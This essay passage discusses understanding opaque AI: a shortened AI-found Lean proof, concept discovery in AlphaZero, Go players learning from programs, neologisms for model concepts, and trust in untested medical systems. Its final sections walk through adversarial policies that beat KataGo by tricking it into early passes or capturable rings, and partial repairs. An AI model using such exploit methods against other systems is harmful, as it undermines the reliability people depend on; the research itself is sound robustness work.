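The new versions passed the same kinds of checks as the original. They compile in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if Mathlib is already built, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. No mathematician had read the compact version from beginning to end when Sernau released it. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking it on 26 November and found no errors.

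A proof even shorter than the compact version may be possible. IT之家 quotes a user called jychang, who was working alone to shorten the proof with a rival AI model and a $100 subscription. He said he had 35,000 lines and was about 70% finished. At that rate the full proof would have been about 50,000 lines, but nobody has checked the unfinished version, and the last part may have been the hardest.

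### Accounts for human readers

Rubinstein has also written a guide to the ideas, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. According to Root.cz, it explains the core argument in 15 steps and connects the zeros of the zeta function with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct whole numbers that must be divisible by a very high power of a prime. Unless such a number is zero, it must be at least as large as that power. Another argument shows that these numbers can't be very large, and combining the two limits leads to the exponent 1/2.

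A reader can grasp that idea in a minute, which suggests that the proof has a plan people can follow. But according to Techno-Science, the second version of the guide, dated 22 November, runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

Two longer accounts try to cover the whole proof. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared 1,155. Both explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language and link it to the verified code. AI did much of the writing, and by the end of November no independent person had reviewed either account in full. After the Cambridge finding on Navier–Stokes, reviewers will need to confirm both that these texts make sense and that they describe the proof Lean checked.

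The length of the real accounts matches an early guess by Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London. He told WIRED that mathematicians working together could bring a readable proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. IT之家's article also estimates fewer than 1,300 pages for the compact version, but it scales down the 250,000 pages that Alpöge had made up, so it is close to the real length only by coincidence.

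Saha also said that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, because understanding lets mathematicians extend the result and form new conjectures. *FT*, Vedomosti's Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says that in October Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, learned that a proof by OpenAI settled something his own research depended on. The proof made his work simpler, but he doubted whether anyone understood it. Without that understanding, he could use the theorem but couldn't adapt the proof's method to the next problem.

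Other people or machines may still be able to extend a method before it is well understood. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider class of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on three further assumptions that stand for published theorems. Somebody now has to confirm that each assumption exactly matches the cited theorem, because the kernel can't check this.

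A person may also have found a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reports that they were still working through it in late November. For now, Masullo can explain the draft but nobody has verified it, while Alpöge's proof has been verified but has no author who can explain it. If both proofs are correct, comparing them would show how much of the machine's approach a person would have taken anyway.

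### Why a network is harder to shorten

The Riemann case shows that the first solution a machine finds can be far longer than it needs to be. Software could delete only the 8% of the code that the proof did not use, but a rewrite made the proof much shorter, partly by proving things differently. Similarly, failing to simplify the solution found by AlphaGo or another learned system is only weak evidence that no simpler solution exists.

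But this is one case, and an unusually favourable one, because nobody had tidied the original before its release. Fifty years after the four-colour theorem was first proved, people still need a computer to check the proof, even though another team reduced the list of arrangements to 633 in 1997. Some results may have no proof short enough for a person to work through.

Proofs are also easier to shorten than networks because they are built from lemmas. A lemma is an intermediate result with a precise statement, and the rest of the proof depends only on that statement. Anyone can replace the lemma's own proof with a shorter one without changing anything else. Lemmas are completely separate in this sense, unlike the rooms in Simon's building, which always leak a little heat to each other. This separation also allows 792 files to be divided among many readers, each of whom can take the others'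 results as given.

A neural network has explicit arithmetic but no such statements. No part of AlphaGo's value network comes with a description of its contribution that would stay true if someone replaced the part. Sernau could try a bold simplification and use Lean to check whether the theorem still held. An engineer who simplifies a network can usually only compare its outputs with the old ones on a sample of inputs, and the two versions may differ on other inputs. Engineers do train small networks to imitate large ones, often with little loss of accuracy, but the small networks are also sets of unlabeled numbers.

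## Concepts that machines have and people lack

Some of a network's unnamed numbers may stand for ideas that a person could learn. Chess is a good place to look for them because people have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries, programs play it far better than any person, and a player who learns something useful should find better moves. Researchers have searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

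*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with two overlapping sets. H is the knowledge people have about a subject, including their concepts and the abilities that come from them, and M is the machine's equivalent. M ∩ H is the knowledge they share, H − M is the knowledge only people have, and M − H is the knowledge only the machine has. A concept here is a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task.

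M − H depends on whose knowledge we count and when, just as opacity is relative to a person and a time in Humphreys's definition. A grandmaster's H is much larger than a beginner's, and an idea leaves a person's M − H as soon as they learn it.

Schut and colleagues say that a machine can outplay people through sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, or knowledge that people don't have. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge. That definition is generous, because a new combination of familiar ideas should be much easier to learn than an idea with no human counterpart. Their main example of M − H is AlphaGo's move 37. The move was rare in human play, but that doesn't establish that a new concept was behind it.

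### Whether machine concepts can be translated

Some philosophers doubt that people can express a machine's concepts at all. Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, argues that human abstractions and those of deep neural networks are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. Her example, much like Burrell's digit reader, is a network that recognises a handwritten zero from patterns of lighter and darker pixels rather than from its oval shape. She says that no programmer would or could have formed these representations.

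Fazi argues that to explain something is to communicate it, and that communication requires some experience that both sides share. On this view, people and networks have no such experience in common, so researchers who try to translate a network's abstractions into human ones may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Fazi presents this as a risk and leaves open what a successful explanation would be.

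The claim about shared experience is the weakest part of the argument. AlphaZero is very different from a grandmaster, but both face the same board, rules and results, which may be enough for them to arrive at some of the same concepts. The handwritten zero shows that a network can use a different method from ours, but we might still learn to describe that method.

Fazi takes the idea of incommensurability from the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who applied it to successive scientific theories. Both held that incommensurable theories can still be compared. Kuhn also distinguished translating a term from interpreting it. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for "phlogiston", the substance that burning things were once thought to release, but historians can learn how eighteenth-century chemists used the word. In the same way, people might learn a machine's concept from examples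 even if Fazi is right about translation and no existing word or phrase matches the concept. Experiments can test whether they do.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet some of what it learned was already familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in its network. A linear probe is a simple formula meant to predict a concept from the activations at one layer.

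The researchers first write the concept as a function c of the position. For example, c could be 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They then record the activations z for many positions and choose the probe's weights w and constant b to minimise

Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the probe's error. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which favors probes that use only a few activations, and λ sets how strongly. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new positions, the layer contains the concept in a form that is easy to read out.

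McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for parts of the handwritten scoring formula of the chess program Stockfish 8, and for 116 concepts of their own. They compared each probe with probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network, to check that training had made a difference. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly.

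The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation using only the number of pieces of each kind that the two sides had. After 128,000 steps, the piece values that gave the best predictions were close to those beginners learn, such as a queen being worth about nine pawns. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 32,000 evaluated the worth of pieces soundly, while the version from step 16,000 did not, and that the next improvement was mainly in evaluating king safety. This fits the order in which the concepts appeared in the network.

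These results are evidence that people and networks share some concepts, but not that they share all of them. A probe can find only a concept that someone has already written as a formula, so probing can't find the concepts in M − H. It also can't show whether the network uses the information. For instance, a probe could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of the network's main body, and the measure had almost no influence on the evaluation.

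AlphaZero also showed signs of knowledge beyond the list of human concepts. The match with Stockfish's measure of threats improved for much of training, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. When the team used a computer to split the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, they could not explain most of those in the later layers.

M also varies from one training run to another. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are a knight move known as the Berlin defence and a one-square pawn move, and many experts consider them equally good. McGrath's team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move over 85%. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, here in chess-playing networks rather than statistical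 models. Anyone who studied only one of these networks might mistake its preference for a discovery about chess.

AlphaZero and human players also reached these openings differently. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 legal first moves nearly equal probability, then narrowed them down until its choice was about as varied as an even choice among seven. Human first moves became more varied over time. In recorded games before 1800, nearly everyone moved the king's pawn, but by the end of the twentieth century, top players' choices were about as varied as an even choice among four. However, the human records mostly cover experts, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner, so the contrast may be weak evidence of how people learn.

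### Looking ahead inside the network

Like chess players, AlphaZero looks ahead. It does this with an explicit search, but its network seems to look ahead a little before the search starts. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of the positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. They suspect that the network was already taking the rest of the exchange into account.

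In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested this idea directly on Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. They picked puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without looking ahead.

In one test, the researchers replaced the activations for one square with activations from a slightly different position, then measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was unusually large for squares where pieces would land later in the best line. Cutting a single connection that carries information between such squares also hurt the choice of move far more than cutting most other connections. The researchers then trained a probe that predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy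 in positions with a single best line.

The first two tests are stronger evidence than a probe, because they change the network and observe the effect. But Jenner and colleagues could not describe the algorithm the network uses to look ahead, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

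But look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", where its middle layers rank the right move first but its final output does not. The paper concludes that the look-ahead still works in these puzzles and that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain kinds of move, override it.

An explanation can describe one mechanism accurately and still lead people to wrong predictions about the whole network. "It looks ahead" is a true and readable description of part of what Leela's network does, but someone who relied on it would predict the wrong move in the forgotten puzzles.

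### Searching for what people don't know

Look-ahead and piece values belong to M ∩ H, since every chess player knows them. To find concepts in M − H, Schut and colleagues needed a method that didn't begin with a list of human concepts. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it searched but didn't choose, and looked for something inside the network that separates the two.

To decide which layers to search, the team fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered at each layer. At layer 19, the last in the network's main body, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The gap was similar at layer 23, in the part that proposes moves, so the team searched these two layers. They also chose positions on which two late versions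 of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other, so the disagreements were likely to involve things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies the line it prefers and some worse ones. A candidate concept is a list of numbers v, one for each activation in the layer. The computer finds it by solving this problem:

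minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t,j for every step t and every rejected line j

Here z⁺_t are the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻_t,j are those at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step j. The product v·z multiplies each activation by the matching number in v and adds the results, so it measures how strongly the concept is present. The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected ones. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, makes most of them zero.

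Suppose there are only three activations, and the chosen line gives (2, 5, 1) while the rejected line gives (2, 1, 2). The first activation is the same in both, so it can't separate them. The second is four higher in the chosen line, and the third is one lower. If the gap must be at least 1, the smallest solution is v = (0, 0.25, 0), which uses only the second activation. Requiring a gap is necessary in practice, because a v of all zeros satisfies the conditions as written and has the smallest possible size.

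This procedure yields many candidates, some familiar and some tied to a single position. The first filter is whether a candidate can be taught. The computer collects other positions in which the same v separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. These positions, which Schut's team calls prototypes, serve as teaching examples, like a set of chess puzzles on a single theme.

The student is the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same best move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train it on some of the prototypes by adjusting its move probabilities towards those of the finished version. They then test it on prototypes it hasn't seen, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

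In the examples Schut and colleagues show, students that learned from prototypes improved much more, including on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues link to the 20% limit. Many of the rejected candidates may therefore have been ideas that earlier versions already had, rather than unteachable ones.

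The second filter measures novelty. From each set of games, the computer derives a list of basic directions in the network's activations, then tries to rebuild v by combining the first k of them. The novelty score is

(error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

A candidate passes the second filter only if its score is positive for every k the team tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

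The first filter is the more convincing of the two, because it tests whether a concept helps an agent to play. The novelty score measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, which is only a rough stand-in for what people know. Grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to use, perhaps because good opponents avoid them, and the score would count those ideas as new. AlphaZero's games might also cover more directions because they contain stranger positions. The team replies that the raw board positions in the two sets cover almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people, so more varied positions can't easily explain the gap. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a particular concept is unknown to people.

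### Teaching four grandmasters

The main test of both filters was whether strong players could learn the concepts. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the four who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held a world championship title of some kind. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

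In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, or described the concepts in words. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
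|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Their results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The players called the ideas clever and interesting, but also complicated and hard to spot. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into moving a pawn in front of the king, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly wasted move matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that normally leaves White about three pawns worse off. Because Black's pawn has moved, Black's king is exposed and White stands better;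 otherwise White would be losing.

Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn next to White's own king. The grandmaster who worked on the concept failed all four puzzles before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards. In comments that the journal version keeps anonymous, the grandmaster gave sensible reasons for the queen move. It stops an enemy knight from reaching a strong square, protects a pawn, and puts the queen on a better square for the later sacrifice, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

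So the player could explain the move, but explaining a move is easier than saying what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, though they say this description may be incomplete. Chess players already know every part of it, so the concept looks more like a new combination of known ideas than knowledge with no human counterpart. The same may be true of other concepts the method found.

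The study also can't show that the players learned specific concepts, because it had no control group. When the student was a network, the team compared lessons based on a concept with lessons based on random positions, but it made no such comparison with the grandmasters. Half of the grandmasters could have studied equally difficult AlphaZero lines unrelated to the test concepts. If that half had improved just as much as the others, the players would have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, because they routinely look for unusual ideas.

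The numbers are also small. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error is too low, because the reported counts for the thirteen concepts imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. Chance would not easily explain the average gain even with a standard error of 0.32, but a simpler test is less favourable. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The last player's gain is also misreported as 6 percentage points, when going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of 9.

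Players got credit only for choosing AlphaZero's move, even if they found a different move that was equally good. AlphaZero is stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good one, but the Ruy Lopez example shows that even two AlphaZero networks can disagree on a choice that experts consider equal. An independent chess program could have scored each answer by how much it worsened the position, which would have distinguished playing better from imitating AlphaZero.

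The human study is preliminary, as Schut and colleagues say. Its results make it plausible that excellent players can learn something from AlphaZero's internal concepts by studying examples. Outsiders can't repeat the whole procedure on AlphaZero because its code and games are not public, but they could try it on Leela with more players and a control group.

### What Go players learned

Professional Go offers a much larger, though unplanned, test. Since about 2017, players have been able to study with programs far stronger than themselves. If these programs contain knowledge that people can absorb, human play should have improved.

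Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths looked for such a change in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller difference meant a better decision. The analysis took 58 billion simulated game patterns.

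The quality of human decisions rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more novel moves, defined as those that led to sequences not seen in earlier games. Novel moves became associated with better decisions than before. Shin's team suggests that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, and that this exploration improved their play.

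The long record before 2016 makes it unlikely that the rise just continued an old trend. But every professional had access to the programs at about the same time, so no comparable group went without them. As in the grandmaster study, the measure also favours moves that a program rates highly. This matters less here, because Go programs beat people so reliably that their estimates are a good guide to who is winning.

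A more serious objection is that players might have memorised the programs' openings without understanding them. Opening positions recur often enough to make memorising them worthwhile, and Shin's study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a separate study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, examined 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals between 2015 and 2020. It found the largest improvement early in the game, which is what memorisation would produce. Choi's team points out that players are also most uncertain early on, so good advice should help most then. The study also found that players made fewer errors, that their worst mistakes were less severe, and that younger players gained more than older ones.

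Some evidence suggests that players did more than memorise a program's moves. In *After AI beat them, professional Go players got better and more creative*, an essay on the Shin study, Henrik Karlsson reports that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program. The other 60% came from moves that differed from the program's choice, so players can't have copied them directly. Memorised openings may still explain some of that 60%, if they lead to positions that are easier to play.

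A well-known change in Go openings shows how players can mix memorisation and understanding. Teachers used to warn against invading the corner at the 3–3 point early in the game, because the invader gets a little territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the centre. Programs made the early invasion popular. In their version, the invader skips a traditional exchange of moves that strengthens the wall, which keeps the initiative and leaves the wall with weaknesses. A player can copy the sequence without knowing this reason, but it can be stated in one sentence and helps in other positions. As with move 37, it is harder to explain why the resulting whole-board position is good.

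Players also disagree about whether the change has been good for Go. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that people used to admire creativity and originality in the game, and that much of this had disappeared since AI came. Shin's figures on novelty seem to contradict him, but they could both be right if professionals now play more moves that have never been recorded before but invent fewer of them themselves.

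Researchers could test how much players understand by giving them positions that no opening leads to and asking for both a move and a reason. Players who understand the ideas behind the sequences they learned should do better than professionals did before 2016, but those who only memorised the sequences should not.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Examples work for a few experts with time to study them, but people usually pass on concepts with words. Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas we already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

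Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, develops this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They treat explanation as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ. They propose coining new words, some for human concepts we want machines to learn and some for machine concepts we want to learn. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

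Their test adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. The researchers train the model on examples of the concept while changing only the new word's list. Since nothing else in the model changes, whatever the new word does must come from abilities the model already had. One such word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers to the same question more varied.

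In a follow-up from later that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues taught models new words for other concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. They also asked the models to explain these words in plain English. To check whether the explanations were faithful, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's explanation and measured whether it had the same effect on the answers. Some explanations passed this test.

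With this test, Hewitt's team also found what it calls machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that affect the model much as the new word does but seem to people unrelated to it. One was "lack". When asked for a "lack" answer, the model replied very briefly, although few English speakers would understand the request that way. A person reading the model's explanation would probably have dismissed the word as a mistake, and only the experiment showed that it worked.

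These are modest examples of a meaning that a machine has and people lack. Most of the new words, though, went from people to machines and stood for concepts that everyone already understands, such as length. Neither paper tests whether a person can learn a word for a concept that only the machine had and then use it to solve a new problem. The AlphaZero concepts would suit such a test, since the prototype puzzles are public. One group of players could study them with an invented name for each concept, and another could study them without names.

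## Relying on a system nobody understands

A doctor whose software finds signs of disease in a scan has to decide whether to treat the patient, usually without knowing how the software reached its result. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to act on such an output. Some think it is enough that the software performed well in testing, while others think serious decisions call for a model people can read. The patient may want reasons even if the doctor doesn't need them.

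### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London defends reliance on tested performance by pointing to medicine itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, and theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong.
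2. A careful trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.
3. Preferring a less accurate method because people can explain it harms some patients.
4. Where causes are poorly understood, doctors should therefore judge a diagnostic system by how well it does in tests, even if they can't explain it.

Medical history supports the first step well. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer and had to stop early because those who took it got more cancer and died more often than those who didn't.

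The third step is more open to challenge. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Other philosophers reply that a patient's health depends on what the doctor does with a system's output, so a less accurate system that doctors can interpret might still lead to better results. Trials could test this, and London himself wants new systems compared with usual care in trials. He also wants regulators to approve each system only for specific tasks, as they do with drugs, and hospitals to keep checking its accuracy. On his reading of the pneumonia case, the mistake would have been to use the model for a decision nobody had tested it on.

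The medicine analogy supports relying on systems that researchers have tested about as thoroughly as a drug, which takes much more than a good score on old data. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients at random and measure what happens to them. A test on held-out records measures only whether a model predicts the label, which is weak evidence about whether patients do better when doctors act on the prediction. A network's results can also change when a hospital uses a new camera, whereas a pill contains the same chemical in every hospital.

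### Reliability as a reason to believe

Computational reliabilism gives the same idea a general form. *Grounds for trust* (2019) develops it for computer simulations from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which says roughly:

If S's belief in p at time t results from a reliable process m, then S is justified in believing p at t.

Someone who counts two apples and two more is justified in believing that there are four, even without a theory of arithmetic, because counting small numbers is usually reliable. Similarly, someone is justified in believing a statement about a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its specification and against the world, from seeing whether other models agree, from the program's past successes and failures,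 and from experts' knowledge.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He calls it externalist because the belief is justified by the algorithm's reliability rather than by anything people can show about its inner workings. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that opaque medical systems are therefore less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars think.

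People do trust their eyesight and memory in this way. But reliabilism has an old difficulty called the generality problem. Every output comes from many processes at once. A diagnosis might come from a particular network, from that network used with a particular camera, and from that network used with that camera on patients over 80. The process could be reliable under one of these descriptions and unreliable under another, and the definition doesn't tell the doctor which to use. In practice, people tend to use the description they have data for.

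Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it stops people from making sure a model works in new settings or from making good decisions with its help. On this view, a hospital that can test a model on its own patients has less need to understand it than one that can't.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, thinks that interpretability is often the wrong thing to ask for. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Lipton's three kinds of transparency support this point. People usually want interpretability for a further purpose, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision, which they can often achieve by other means. She concludes that they should start from the purpose and treat interpretability as one possible way to achieve it.

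The health-cost algorithm supports Krishnan's argument, since Obermeyer's team found its fault by comparing its scores with other records. But the team knew to look for racial bias and had the data to measure it. A readable model can reveal a fault nobody had thought of, as the pneumonia model did with chest pain. Krishnan's argument therefore works best for problems people already know to look for.

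John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people hold machines to a standard of transparency that human judgement doesn't meet. They think a person and a machine doing the same job should meet the same standard. Human experts can't report what happens in their brains, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations formed after deciding, yet we accept their decisions. If that is reasonable, it is unfair to reject a machine because nobody can trace its inner workings, and we should require only the kind of reasons that people give each other.

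The weak point in this argument is its starting principle, because two workers can do the same job but pose different risks. Doctors know how a tired colleague tends to go wrong, and they can question one whose diagnosis looks odd. Different doctors also tend to make mistakes about different patients, while every copy of a network makes the same ones. A stricter standard for machines may be justified if they fail in ways that no competent person would, as they do in Go.

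### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. They could run any position through KataGo's network but did not look at its parameters.

The attacker trained much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so the team started with an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

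The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. After the team stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

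KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. It needs only about 64 visits, or simulations, per move to outplay the best humans. With 4,096 visits per move, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an internet server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading programs.

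KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to play and analyse games. Its record over those years was excellent and showed no sign of the weakness, which, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited before.

### Repairs that only partly worked

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The new networks soon beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against these networks and two defences of their own.

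For one of these defences, Tseng's team alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The other defence used a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on large groups. To test this theory, the team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With a lot of search, it reached roughly the level of the best humans.

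| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

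Each version's result comes from a different attacker, so the table doesn't rank the defences precisely. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary. All the attacks in the table use some kind of ring. Another attacker used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

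The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against any single known attack took little effort, but new attackers kept finding variations that a person would handle as easily as the original.

The transformer's losses rule out convolution as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes. Combining the two designs may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests such a combination against the original ring attacker and reports fewer losses. The combination may still be vulnerable to new attackers, as KataGo was after repairs that stopped the original one.

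The Go studies weaken the case for trusting a system on its record more than they strengthen the case for explanation. More hostile testing found the weakness, which nobody had found by looking inside the network. Wang's team later compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring, and found that the activations diverged sharply in a few places in one layer. The fault now takes one sentence to describe, and a novice can learn to avoid it in minutes, but the developers have not managed to train it away.

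### What a winning record licenses

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This is a strong result, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the system. But it applies only to new cases from the same source as the old ones.

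If the new cases come from a different source, the limit gets weaker. Let P(x) be how often a case x came up in testing and Q(x) how often it comes up in use, and suppose no case is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing. Then

failure rate in use = Σ Q(x)·f(x) ≤ w · Σ P(x)·f(x) = w × failure rate in testing

where f(x) is the chance that the system fails on x. With a rate of 0.3% in testing and w = 10, the rate in use is at most 3%. Once w passes about 330, the limit is above 100% and tells us nothing. Ring positions that matter are very rare in ordinary Go, but an attacker creates one in every game, so w is enormous.

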